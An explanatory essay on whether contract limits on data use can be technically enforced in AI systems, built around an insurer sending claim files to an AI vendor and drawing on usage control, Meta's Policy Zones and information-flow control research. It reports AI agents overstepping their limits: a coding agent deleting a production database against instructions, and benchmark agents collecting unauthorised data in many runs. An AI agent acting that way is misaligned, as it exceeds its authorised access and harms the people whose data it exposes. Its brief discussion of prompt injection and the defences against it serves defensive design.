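# Can contractual limits on data use be technically enforced inside AI systems?

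## What does a limit on data use promise, and where does the data go?

Organisations and individuals give AI systems large amounts of text, such as contracts to summarise, customer letters to answer and source code to debug. Many do so under a use limit, a contract term that fixes what the recipient may use the data for, who may use it and for how long. Common examples are "only to provide the service", "not for training" and "deleted after 30 days". Such terms are older than AI and suit databases fairly well, because a database record sits in a known place where an administrator can find, restrict and erase it. An AI system spreads the same record over several places, including the trained model, where no administrator can look it up. Whether a use limit can be technically enforced therefore depends on what it promises and where the data has gone.

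An insurer might send claim files to an AI vendor whose software drafts replies to the claimants. The contract might allow the vendor to use the files only to draft those replies, forbid training on them and require deletion after 30 days. A file might hold a name and address, a doctor's report, photographs of a car and an adjuster's notes on whether the claim is believable. The vendor may rent the model that writes the replies from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For the insurer's limits to hold, that company must also follow them, even though it has no contract with the insurer.

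### The parts of the clause

The core of the insurer's clause is the permitted purpose, which is narrower than what standard terms allow. In its services agreement for businesses, OpenAI agrees to use customer content only as necessary to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. The last two purposes can both involve inspecting content for reasons unrelated to any claimant's letter. A vendor that promises to use data "only to draft replies" but rents its model on those terms has promised the insurer a stricter limit than the model's provider has promised the vendor.

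The large providers make business customers much the same promise about training. OpenAI promises not to use their content to "develop or improve" its services without explicit agreement. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid the company to train models on it, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* commits the company not to train on customer data without prior permission or instruction. These promises differ in scope. "Develop or improve" would also cover testing a new model on old claim files, which is not training. Anthropic's ban covers only training, but a separate confidentiality clause limits the company to uses that the contract calls for.

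All of these promises have an exception for customer consent, which a customer can give by changing a setting. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer that switches on "Development Partner Mode" lets Anthropic train on whatever the customer submits. Here the customer is the vendor, so one of the vendor's employees could break the insurer's ban by changing that setting, without Anthropic breaking any of its promises.

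A 30-day retention limit matches the default at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic keeps some data longer. According to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic deletes data sent through its API (the interface by which other firms' software calls the model) within 30 days. If its automated classifiers flag content as a breach of its usage policy, however, it keeps the content for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. A claim file about an arson attack could conceivably be flagged. In products that save conversations, Anthropic clears its back-end storage within 30 days of the user's deletion, so a conversation deleted on day 30 may survive until day 60. Anthropic also destroys confidential material on request, except for copies in automatic backups and anything the law requires it to keep. Some customers negotiate zero-retention agreements,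 under which the provider stores nothing once it has answered, but Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) requires 30-day retention even for these customers when they use its most capable models.

Subcontractors add more companies to the chain. Under the data processing addendum to OpenAI's business agreement (OpenAI, 2025), customers give OpenAI general permission to use subcontractors from a published list. A customer may object to a new subcontractor within 30 days, and either side may end the contract if they find no solution. OpenAI must bind each subcontractor to comparable duties and is responsible for its failures, within the agreement's limits on liability. Resale can also add a company, as when Google Cloud offers Anthropic's models subject to Anthropic's own terms. A claim file may therefore pass from insurer to vendor to cloud company to model maker under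 a different contract at each step, only one of which the insurer signed.

The insurer's clause does not cover derived data, which is a common gap. Vendors often seek rights over de-identified data, meaning data stripped of names and other identifiers. Anthropic may anonymise an organisation's data for research or statistics, and keep it longer, if the contract permits. Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, objects that anonymisation can remove identity but leave the data's competitive value intact. In Brown's example, a manufacturer's failure records improve a vendor's shared system, which then helps the manufacturer's rivals spot the same faults without seeing any of its documents. For an insurer, the equivalent would be the patterns its adjusters use to recognise a staged accident.

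### Consumer accounts and the word "improve"

The promises are weaker if an adjuster pastes the same claim file into a personal chatbot account. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on individual users' content unless they opt out. Even after a user opts out, rating an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down may release the entire conversation for training. Anthropic trains on consumer chats if the user's settings allow it, and may then keep them in de-identified form for up to five years. A user can withdraw permission for future training, but according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the data stays in models already trained and in training runs under way.

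Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) allows the company to use data to "maintain and improve our services" and to develop new ones, and both uses extend to the generative models behind the services. If users turn off activity saving, Google keeps chats for 72 hours and does not train on them unless the user sends feedback. This setting does not control whether Google creates anonymised data from chats. If a human reviewer has examined a chat, Google keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat.

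Business contracts use the same verb. Software vendors have long reserved the right to use customer data to "improve" a product, and a customer who signed such a term ten years ago probably had bug fixes in mind. Venable's *Contracting for AI Model Training*, a note by a US law firm, warns that "improve", "build" and "enhance" can each authorise model training. It is harder to establish how many contracts go that far. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) reports an analysis from Stanford Law School's CodeX center in which 92% of AI contracts claimed rights to use data beyond what the service needed, against a market average of 63%. Those rights need not include training, so the figure is better evidence of loose drafting than of permission to train. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, warned in 2024 that vendors whose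 terms don't already permit AI training may be acting unfairly or deceptively if they quietly rewrite their privacy commitments to allow it.

### Purpose limitation

European law turns part of this bargaining into a duty. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for a specified, explicit and legitimate purpose and bars them from using it for an incompatible one, a principle called purpose limitation. CNIL, the French data protection authority, asks developers of general-purpose models to state the type of system and the capabilities they can reasonably foresee. CNIL accepts a large language model that can answer questions, translate and summarise text as specific enough, but not "development and improvement of an AI system". Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) leaned the same way in its *Generative AI second call for evidence*,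 a consultation that sets out emerging thinking, not final guidance. The ICO treats building a model and building an application on top of it as separate purposes. A developer who wants to reuse personal data to train another model must ask whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, and a key factor is what people reasonably expected when the processing began.

A claimant who sends in a doctor's report expects the insurer to read it, but is unlikely to expect it to be used to train a model that other companies use. The principle therefore supports the insurer's clause, but only for personal data. It doesn't cover the adjusters' methods for detecting fraud once they are separated from any claimant, so those methods depend on the contract. Under the law, the insurer is the controller, which decides why and how to process the data, and the vendor is a processor, which acts on instructions.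 Venable notes that a vendor that trains a shared model on customers' personal data may itself become a controller, with a controller's obligations.

### The path of a claim file

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running enormous quantities of text through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights so that it predicts that text better. Using the trained model to answer a question does not change the weights, so a claim file sent to the model affects them only if someone later trains on that file.

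To request a reply, the vendor's software assembles a context, which is the text the model works from for that one request. The context holds the vendor's instructions, the claim file, any tool results and the conversation so far. Some of this text may come from retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents and copies the relevant ones into the context. The model retains nothing of the file after it replies.

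The systems around the model do retain data. To avoid repeating work, a provider may cache the intermediate numbers the model computes from a text. OpenAI may hold these in encrypted form for up to 24 hours, and Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* describes a default cache, held only in memory, of inputs, outputs and data derived from them. OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

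Files that the vendor uploads, the searchable stores it builds for retrieval and the conversations it saves have no such time limit. OpenAI keeps them until the vendor deletes them or, for files, until an expiry date the vendor has set. OpenAI's data processing addendum also makes the vendor, as the customer, responsible for configuring retention. If a claim file is still in a document store on day 31, the vendor has broken its promise to the insurer, even though OpenAI has met its own obligations. If the vendor has connected the model to an outside company's tool, that company's retention policy covers whatever the model sends there.

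Data can also end up in an agent's memory. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop, with tools, so that it can look things up, send messages and take several steps towards a goal. Many agents have a memory that they write to and read from across sessions. After handling a claim, the vendor's agent might note that a certain claimant has a back injury and disputes the valuation. The note is new text with no file number on it, so a deletion job that searches for the original document will miss it.

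The vendor may also want the model to write in the insurer's house style. It would collect a few thousand claim files with the replies that adjusters approved, and use them for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specific dataset. The collection is a set of files that someone can list and erase. Fine-tuning either changes the model's weights or produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights that attaches to an unchanged base model. Anthropic's terms exempt fine-tuning for the customer's sole use from the company's ban on training. The insurer's clause has no such exemption, so fine-tuning even a private model would breach it.

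Finally, training spreads the claim file's influence over a great many of the model's weights, which also carry the influence of everything else in the training set. The file is no longer a separate record there, and no index links a claimant's name to the weights that the file changed. Brown notes that deleting the source afterwards does not necessarily delete what the system learned from it.

### What enforcement can mean, and against whom

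Enforcing a limit on data use can mean preventing a use, bounding its effect, detecting it or undoing it. The vendor prevents training on claim files if it builds the drafting service so that the files cannot enter a training set. It bounds the effect if it trains on the files with a method that caps how much any one file can alter the model. The insurer detects a use if it plants a unique phrase in its files and later finds that a model has learned the phrase. The vendor undoes a use when it erases a stored copy or alters a model to remove a file's influence. Detection does not stop a use, and it matters only where a contract or statute attaches a consequence to the finding. Undoing a use does not recover anything that has already left the system.

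The provider is the hardest party to enforce a limit against, because it runs the computers, holds the logs and can usually alter any safeguard it installed. Another customer of the same vendor has no access to the files, but might receive pieces of them in an answer if the vendor trained a shared model on them or let two clients' document stores mix. An outsider might steal the data, or hide instructions in a document so that the agent carries them out (prompt injection). The agent might also break the limit by accident, using access the vendor properly gave it, for example by attaching the wrong claimant's medical report to an email. Google warns Gemini users that its possible mistakes include "sharing your data with third parties unexpectedly".

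### Contract or architecture

Hahn and Alva (2026), in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work*, argue that a purpose limit must be built into the system because a contractual term alone is no longer enough. They observe that in an ordinary privacy programme, a purpose limit is often a sentence in a notice. That worked while people decided each use of the data. An AI agent may choose its own data, take more than the task requires and move information from one setting to another before the user understands what happened. A purpose such as "assist the user" then permits nearly anything, unless engineers translate it into technical boundaries that specify which tools an agent can call, which datasets and memories it can use, whether data can move between contexts, when a person must confirm an action, and whether outputs may be used for training or analytics. Hahn and Alva also want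 companies to test, before launch, whether the agent tries to access data outside its task and whether anyone can reconstruct afterwards what it accessed.

For the insurer, this would mean an agent that can open only the claim it is answering and cannot send a letter until an adjuster approves it. The argument is convincing for agents that make mistakes, since no contract can bind software. It is weaker for a provider that wants to break the limit, because the provider sets the boundaries and can change them.

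The contrary view is that contracts, audits and penalties are the proper tools for most data. Venable does not go that far, but its advice rests on similar premises. A ban on training may not be the best choice for a customer who would benefit from a better product, and the parties can negotiate what the vendor may use and how. A contract can also cover uses that nobody foresaw when engineers built the system. Technical separation costs money, and Venable notes that private versions of a model may cost more. Penalties also have some force, and Hahn and Alva themselves draw their lessons from FTC cases against companies, including the Amazon Alexa case, which concerned users' wish to delete their data and keep it out of training.

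How well those tools work depends on the terms. A customer may audit OpenAI's handling of personal data at most once a year and at its own expense, and where the law allows, OpenAI may supply a summary of existing audit reports instead. Anthropic limits its liability for a breach of this kind to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a vendor that spent $40,000 in that time could recover at most $40,000 in damages, though it could still ask for an injunction. OpenAI has a similar cap but lifts it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, so the cap still covers ordinary carelessness. These terms are probably enough to deter misuse of photographs of dented cars, but not of doctors' reports, because the possible harm to claimants bears no relation to the vendor's fees and the insurer may never learn of a breach.

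## Can software check what data is being used for?

Software can check which program requested a claim file, when it made the request and where it sent the result. It can't directly observe the purpose, which depends on why someone acts. Engineers therefore enforce limits on purpose by turning them into rules about things software can observe, and some parts of a contract translate into such rules much better than others.

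### From access to usage

Most systems protect data with access control, which means rules about who may read or change it. Once an administrator grants a right, it allows repeated access until someone revokes it. Access control is poorly suited to enforcing a use limit, because most of the insurer's clause concerns what happens after the vendor has opened the file. In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, Park and Sandhu (2004) proposed a broader approach called usage control, whose rules still apply after someone has gained access to the data.

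Their model bases each decision on authorizations, obligations and conditions. Authorizations compare attributes of the user and the data, such as an identity or a security label. Obligations are actions someone must take to use the data. Conditions concern the surroundings, such as the state of the system. The software can check all three before and during use. Use can also change the attributes; buying an e-book, for example, reduces the reader's account balance. For a claim file, an authorization might require that the vendor has assigned the drafting service to that claim, an obligation might require a log entry for each access, and a condition might require the work to run during office hours. If the insurer closes the claim while an agent is writing a letter, the software can withdraw the file.

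The software cannot make deletion after 30 days a precondition of using the data, because the duty falls due after the use. It can only refuse further use or erase the file itself. Continuous decisions also make it harder to state what the system should do. *Specifying a Usage Control System* identifies obligations and simultaneous activity as particular difficulties. For example, two agents may be reading the same file when the claim closes.

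The checks would also have to run on the vendor's computers. Park and Sandhu observe that digital rights management, the technology publishers use to restrict copying, lets a provider control what happens on a customer's machine. With privacy, the person who supplies the data wants to control what the service provider does with it. The insurer would therefore need trustworthy checking software on the vendor's computers, and Park and Sandhu do not discuss how to design it.

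### Attaching a purpose to data

In 2002, Agrawal and colleagues proposed "Hippocratic databases", which attach purpose and consent to data and enforce them at the time of access (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026, *Agents That Know Too Much*). Byun and Li later developed purpose-based access control, which assigns purposes to records and to job roles and grants access when the two match. But Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, point out that this method does not explain which purposes belong to which roles, and that someone in the right role can still use a record for the wrong reason. The method suits a hospital that lets physicians open any record in case of an emergency, but it is not suited to catching a physician who abuses that access.

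Both methods govern data inside one organisation's systems. Sticky policies attach constraints that travel with the data to other organisations. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is a standard, machine-readable format for expressing such constraints as permissions, prohibitions and duties. Data spaces, in which companies exchange data under shared rules, can use such policies to record the terms of each exchange. The insurer could send each claim file with a tag that permits reply drafting, prohibits training and sets a deletion date. A vendor that intends to comply could then have its software read the tag instead of relying on employees to remember the contract, but the tag would not stop a vendor from copying the text without it.

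These schemes also depend on someone stating the purpose of a request truthfully. In many systems the purpose is a text field that the requester fills in. *Data-Purpose Laundering Prevention* (Das, 2026), an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force and not a standard, argues that checking this field shows only that the requester knows which label to write. In Das's example, a delivery service holds a customer's address. An advertising system that would use the address to estimate the customer's income can label its request "delivery".

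Das would ignore the label and check records that the requester cannot edit. These would show whether the request came from the delivery service, whether the order exists, whether the address belongs to that order and whether the destination is the assigned courier. If any check fails or remains incomplete, the system releases nothing. A claim file would need similar checks on the drafting service, the claim number and the recipient of the letter. These checks would stop an unrelated program from obtaining the file, but Das acknowledges that they cannot stop an authorised recipient from copying it once it is readable.

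### Which rules a monitor can enforce

A monitor is software that watches a program's actions and stops the program before it breaks a rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies exactly which rules a monitor can enforce. As Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result, the actions in a single run must be enough to determine whether that run complies, and a run that complies must not have broken the rule at any earlier point. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property. If a run breaks the rule, it does so after a finite number of actions, and nothing the program does later can make that run comply.

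"Never send a claim file to a training job" is a safety property, because the first transfer breaks the rule and nothing afterwards can repair it. "Delete the file eventually" is not, because the vendor could always still delete the file later. Adding a deadline makes it one, since "delete within 30 days" is broken if the file still exists when the 30 days end. Enforcing that deadline requires a monitor that can itself delete the file, because one that can only halt programs would leave the file in place.

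Rules against influence are harder to check. Suppose that one claimant's medical report must not affect the letter to another claimant. The record of a single run cannot show what the letter would have been if the report had been different. Testing the rule means comparing pairs of runs whose inputs differ only in the report, and the letter must be the same in every such pair. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) called requirements on whole sets of runs hyperproperties and showed that they can express secure information flow, which rules about individual runs cannot.

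*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys algorithms for verifying and monitoring such requirements. Language models are difficult to check because the number of possible medical reports is enormous. Models also usually choose their words partly at random, so a tester would have to compare the probabilities of different letters instead of just comparing two letters. Engineers can instead enforce a stricter rule through information-flow control. They label the report, carry the label through every computation and block anything labelled from reaching the other letter. This also blocks harmless text, such as a summary that mentions nothing from the report.

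### What it means to act for a purpose

Even a complete log of actions may not show their purpose. Tschantz, Datta and Wing define an action as being for a purpose if it is part of a plan to achieve that purpose as well as possible. In their example, a hospital physician sends a patient's X-ray to a private practice that the physician owns. US health-privacy rules allow this for treatment, but the physician might be doing it for profit.

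An auditor models the physician's situation as a Markov decision process. The model lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of each outcome and a reward, which is a number for how well each action serves the purpose of treatment. A discount factor makes later rewards worth less. The auditor works out which plans earn the highest expected reward and discards any that contain redundant steps. If none of the remaining plans could have produced the logged actions, the physician broke the rule.

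In the worked example, a diagnosis earns a reward of 12, and in 90% of cases the physician can make it from the X-ray alone. Sending the X-ray away in those cases delays the diagnosis by a step, which lowers its value from 12γ to 12γ², or from 10.8 to 9.72 if γ is 0.9. No plan made for treatment would include that delay, so the auditor has found a violation. In the other 10% of cases, the physician needs the outside test to reach a diagnosis. Sending the X-ray is then best for treatment, but a physician interested only in the fee would also send it. The logs are the same for either motive, which gives the physician what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability".

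Their survey suggests that most people understand purpose this way. The 187 participants whose answers counted read four versions of a story about a hospital case worker who was allowed to share a patient's record only for treatment. When the case worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the rule. When the plan was only to save money but the treatment succeeded, 71% said the case worker had broken the rule and 24% said the case worker had obeyed it. However, the stories stated the plan, which may have encouraged participants to judge by it.

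In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, the same researchers later applied the idea to the use of information. They imagine an advertising network that has promised not to use a visitor's gender to choose advertisements. One advertisement scores 9 with women and 3 with men, another scores the reverse, and a third scores 7 with both. A network that did not know the visitor's gender would choose the third, because each of the others would average 6. If the network consistently shows women the first advertisement, an auditor can conclude that it used gender. But the test examines only behaviour, so a network that looks up gender and then acts as if it had not would pass.

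These audits need a model of everything relevant that the person or system could have done. Such a model is feasible for one physician's referral but hard to build for an AI vendor with many products and commercial interests. In 2012, a single audit using a small model, with 16,250 states, took between four and 70 minutes on a laptop. *Privacy through Accountability* describes a different audit algorithm, which automatically checks matters such as time limits and leaves questions of purpose and belief to be settled by other means.

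### The insurer's clause as rules

The insurer's clause can be written as five rules, some of which software can check more fully than others. The answers below assume that the vendor runs the checks honestly on its own systems.

| Rule | Can software check it? | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Only the drafting service may open a claim file, and only while the claim is open | Exactly | What the service does with the file afterwards |
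| No training job may read a claim file | Exactly, if the file has the right label and every job passes through the check | Unlabelled copies and notes based on the file |
| The vendor must erase every copy within 30 days | Exactly, for copies on its register | Copies that nobody registered |
| The service may use the file only to draft a reply to that claim | By proxy, through the caller, claim number and destination | A different motive that leads to the same actions |
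| Nothing in the file may influence any other work | Not at all from a single run | Influence that leaves no visible trace, including through people who have read the file |

Software can't directly check that data is used only for drafting replies, so it has to check substitutes such as the caller, claim number and destination. These checks are still useful because they would block a marketing analyst or an agent working on the wrong claim. But an engineer who drafted the same letter with two models to see which is better would pass them all, even though the purpose was to test a product.

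### Policy Zones

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has applied purpose rules to much of its data through a system called Policy Zones. According to Meta (2024), the company previously relied on checks written into individual programs and on access lists for individual datasets. Engineers had to audit the checks repeatedly as the code changed, and the access lists required them to keep data for different purposes physically separate. Neither approach worked well once a single requirement affected dozens of systems, so Meta turned to information-flow control.

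An engineer labels a dataset, for example as messaging data, and a central configuration lists the permitted purposes for data with that label. Anything computed from the dataset must carry restrictions at least as strict as those on the original. When a program submits a database query, a parser works out which tables it would read and write, and a separate service checks this data flow against the labels and the purpose. If the flow passes, the service issues a cryptographically signed token, which the storage system examines before it grants access.

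Meta first runs each new Policy Zones rule in a logging mode that reports violations without blocking them. For each reported flow, engineers label the destination, block the flow, or record that no restricted data passes through it. They then switch on enforcement. According to Meta (2025), Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets and analyses tens of millions of data flows a day. These figures show how widely Meta uses the system, but not how many forbidden flows it misses.

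The labels also apply to AI training. A training job takes on the labels of the data it reads and passes them to the model it produces. Each job also has a "model type", which states a business purpose such as filtering spam. In *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025), Meta describes using this for data from its AI glasses, where a job that uses the protected data starts only if the rules allow all of its training data to be used for the stated purpose. An AI vendor could enforce the insurer's ban on training in much the same way. If it labelled the claim files for reply drafting only, its systems would block a training job that included them, even if the engineer who set up the job had never seen the contract.

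Such a system depends on correct labels, because a wrong one can leave personal data unprotected or restrict data that needs no protection. In a post on how it classifies data, Meta gives the example of an ambiguous field called "age", which may hold a person's age or how long a computer should keep a temporary file. Fixed rules settle about 85% of Meta's classifications, and a language model handles the rest.

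Labels can also spread too far, because even incidental contact with restricted data can make other data restricted, along with everything derived from it. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025), a talk by a Meta engineer, lists this "label creep" among the main design challenges. Meta lets engineers stop a label from spreading if the data has gone through an approved privacy-preserving transformation or if experts have reviewed the case. These decisions are necessary, but a mistaken one would remove the limit from data that should still have it. An AI vendor would face the same decision over de-identified claim files, and would have a commercial reason to lift the limit.

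Some programs are also difficult for Policy Zones to track, particularly those written in general-purpose programming languages rather than as database queries. Meta still keeps some of that processing separate, as it did before Policy Zones. Users who set up training jobs can override the labels that the system infers, so the protection depends partly on controls over the people who choose labels and model types.

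The work took Meta years, and a complex requirement could involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. A small AI vendor has fewer systems to connect, but it would still have to apply the checks to every program that handles claim files. Policy Zones is strong evidence that a company can use software to stop its employees from breaking purpose rules by mistake, but not that the software can stop the company from changing those rules.

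### A purpose for the model

Policy Zones can carry a label from data into a model, but only within Meta's systems. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) want a legal limit that would also apply when a model passes to another organisation. They imagine hospital researchers who train a model to predict psychiatric diagnoses from voice recordings of patients who volunteered their data for clinical research. Because neither the dataset nor the model identifies the patients, the GDPR's purpose limitation would not apply, and the researchers could sell the model to an insurance company, which could use it to assess people who call it. The GDPR would apply to those assessments, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that applicants would have little choice about consenting if refusal meant no insurance.

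Under their proposal, an organisation could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was originally collected. Anyone who trained a model would also have to prove what those purposes were, even if the data was anonymous. Developers would register with a supervisory authority any model suited to high-risk reuse. A vendor that had trained a reply-drafting model on the claim files could not sell it to another insurer to detect fraud, even if nobody could identify a claimant from the weights.

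Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier acknowledge that most earlier writing found purpose limitation incompatible with data mining, because researchers often value data mining for unexpected findings. They reply that their rule concerns the trained model and where people use it, and that protection against abuse would help data-driven research. This is persuasive for a medical model with a clear purpose, but less so for a general-purpose language model. The broad purpose that CNIL accepts for such models would rule out very little, and a narrower one would exclude many of the uses people want them for. Developers who train on text from the web would also struggle to prove why someone first collected each document.

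The rule would also be difficult to enforce technically. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can check who is using it and through which application, but these are again only proxies for the purpose. Anyone with a copy of the weights can ignore a tag on the file and run the model for any purpose. The proposal would then depend on regulators finding and penalising the misuse.

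## What can be enforced while data is in a model's context?

Once the drafting service has put a claim file in a model's context, the easiest way to limit how the file is used is to state the limit in the model's instructions. The vendor might add "use this file only to reply to the claimant." This influences the model but can't stop it from using the file in other ways. Ordinary software around the model can set firmer limits by controlling which files and tools the model gets and where its output may go.

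### Instructions in the prompt

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls limits of this kind "Pretty Please" enforcement. It distinguishes hard mechanisms, which apply a rule the same way every time, from soft ones, which depend on a model and therefore work only some of the time. In one incident it describes, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. If the agent had lacked permission to delete the database, it could not have done so even if it ignored the instructions.

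Instructions are still useful for steering a model towards plans that comply. For a vague rule, such as one against flattering the user, a soft mechanism may be the best available. Baracaldo advises using a hard mechanism wherever the rule is concrete enough for one. Much of the insurer's clause is concrete enough, including the limits on who may open a claim file and who may receive a letter based on it.

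Agents can also exceed limits that nobody has spelled out. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks to test for this, none involving an attacker. An agent can complete each task with the data it is meant to use, but the simulated environment also contains a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but could search private customer records and a manager's mailbox. Software compared the agent's tool calls with a list of unauthorised ones, and a language model judged whether the agent had finished the task.

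Of the 13 models tested, the six that completed more than 90% of the tasks committed violations in 43% to 61% of their runs. Llama 4 Maverick committed violations in 3% of its runs but completed 27% of the tasks. The most common violation was collecting too much data, usually fairly early in the task. Violations were seldom necessary, since on 86% of the tasks at least one run succeeded without one. Using one component to plan and another to act cut one model's violation rate from 61% to 8%, but its success rate in the runs without violations fell from 94% to 23%.

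These figures do not measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to be tempting, and their automatic quality check passed a task only if an agent took a shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs. They also kept explicit prohibitions out of the instructions, so the benchmark does not measure how often a model would ignore "use this only for claims". The results do suggest that the vendor can't rely on an agent to infer the insurer's limits from the nature of the job.

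Contextual integrity is one way to describe those unspoken limits. It holds that a disclosure is acceptable if it fits the norms of the setting and the roles of the sender and recipient. A doctor's report may properly pass from a claimant to an adjuster, but not from the adjuster to the claimant's employer. Cao and colleagues give an example in which two models had to summarise a quarterly financial report in an email to a marketing team. Both completed the task, but one used only the report, while the other also read confidential board minutes and included the next quarter's budget plans. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests an agent across all the kinds of data it handles under a single privacy policy, so it is hard to say how often a claims agent would make this mistake.

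### Narrowing the tools to the request

Since over-collection was the most common violation, one remedy is to remove access that the current request does not need. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, propose a gateway that does this for each request. It turns the user's message into a short-lived certificate listing the permitted kinds of action, the records they may touch and the effects they may have. The gateway then hides tools that the certificate does not cover and checks every call the agent proposes.

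If an adjuster writes "draft a reply on claim 4417", the certificate might allow the agent to read that claim and save a draft letter. The gateway would hide the bulk export tool and reject a call that named another claim, even if the vendor's service had credentials for both. A certificate can only narrow the service's standing permissions. The gateway derives the certificate only from the adjuster's own message, so instructions hidden in a claimant's attachment cannot change it.

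In 306 trials on synthetic tasks, the full system completed no unsafe actions. It accepted some proposals that went beyond the user's request, at rates between 9% and 27%, but kept them all as drafts and never carried them out. A stricter version accepted none of these proposals but did substantially less useful work. Zhu and Wang conclude that the main difficulty is writing a precise certificate, because one that is too broad can permit more than the user asked for while staying within the service's permissions.

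The certificate governs only tool calls. Once a permitted call has fetched the doctor's report, the certificate does not control what the model writes from it, or whether the vendor keeps the text and later uses it to test another product. Zhu and Wang also assume that the company running the gateway is honest. The vendor could therefore use such a gateway to restrict what its agent does, but the gateway would not protect the insurer from a dishonest vendor.

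### Labelling what the model reads

Information-flow control can track the report's contents after the agent has opened it. Agents need this because sensitive text can leak through a database query, a tool call or a saved note before there is a final answer to check. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to developers who can adopt only one advanced mechanism.

Meta applies labels to database queries and training jobs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system that applies them to agents. FIDES labels data when a tool fetches it, and a confidentiality label can list the permitted readers. In the insurer's case, the label on the doctor's report might list the claimant, the adjuster and the adjuster's manager. The label on the notes about whether the claim is believable might list the adjuster,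 the manager and the fraud team.

When the model writes something after reading both documents, the software labels the new text with the readers that the two lists share:

{claimant, adjuster, manager} ∩ {adjuster, manager, fraud team} = {adjuster, manager}

Before each tool call that would send text out, the software checks that every recipient is on the text's list. It would let the agent send this text to the manager but not to the claimant. The model has no part in the decision, so nothing written in the file can change it.

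FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both counts as untrusted. The software can block a consequential action, such as a payment, if the model chose it after reading untrusted text. These labels defend against prompt injection, while the reader lists limit where the data can go.

The same method could label data with its permitted purposes. If one file could be used only for drafting replies, and another for drafting replies and analytics, text derived from both could be used only for drafting replies. Costa and colleagues allow for other kinds of label but focus on confidentiality and trust. Purpose labels would also require someone to state the purpose of each destination correctly, as in Meta's system.

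The insurer would also need the vendor to check queries to the language model. By default, FIDES treats these queries as harmless and applies its rules only to tool calls. If the vendor rents the model, however, the query sends the claim file to another company. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES can check queries too, and the vendor would have to turn this on to control which model providers receive the file.

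### How restrictions accumulate

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a model processes its context as a single stream, which may combine text from many sources. The software can't reliably tell which passages influenced a particular sentence, so the safe choice is to label every output with the combined restrictions of everything in the context. If an agent reads the fraud notes at the start of a session, it is then not allowed to send the claimant anything it writes, even a confirmation that a form has arrived. This is the label creep that Meta encountered, but it is harder to contain in a model's context because a database query at least specifies which columns it uses.

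*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compared FIDES's tracking with a new detector, NeuroTaint. In 140 test scenarios, data from a source did not carry through to the agent's later action. FIDES's tracking flagged 94 of them anyway, and NeuroTaint flagged one.

Dividing the work among several agents can slow label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without running any language models. An agent that handled sensitive data kept the sensitive label from then on. They measured the share of tool calls made under that label, which they assumed a real system might block. The share was lowest when agents could contact each other directly, because an agent that relays data picks up its label too. When four of 20 tool calls introduced sensitive data, routing messages through a central agent raised the share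 about five percentage points above the baseline. Confining the sensitive tools to a few agents lowered the share.

An AI vendor could follow this advice by giving the fraud notes to one agent and the letters to another. But no arrangement in the simulation eliminated label creep. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification, which means deliberately relaxing a label.

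Another option is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labelling this way on an agent running the small model Qwen3-8B, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. That may be a good trade-off for photographs of dented cars. For medical reports, it would turn a firm rule into one that occasionally fails. Enforcing a limit through the prompt has the same weakness to a greater degree.

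### Keeping restricted data away from the planning model

FIDES instead keeps restricted data out of the context of the planning model, which chooses the agent's actions. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than that context, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can then use a second, isolated model, which has no tools, to write a letter from the variable's contents. The software stores the letter in another variable and inserts its text when the planning model calls the tool that sends it.

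For claim 4417, the isolated model could write one letter to the claimant using only the doctor's report and another to the manager using the fraud notes. Each letter would have its own label, and neither would restrict work on the next claim. A letter to the claimant that drew on the fraud notes would still be blocked. FIDES limits how far a restriction spreads, but keeps the restriction on text that depends on the data.

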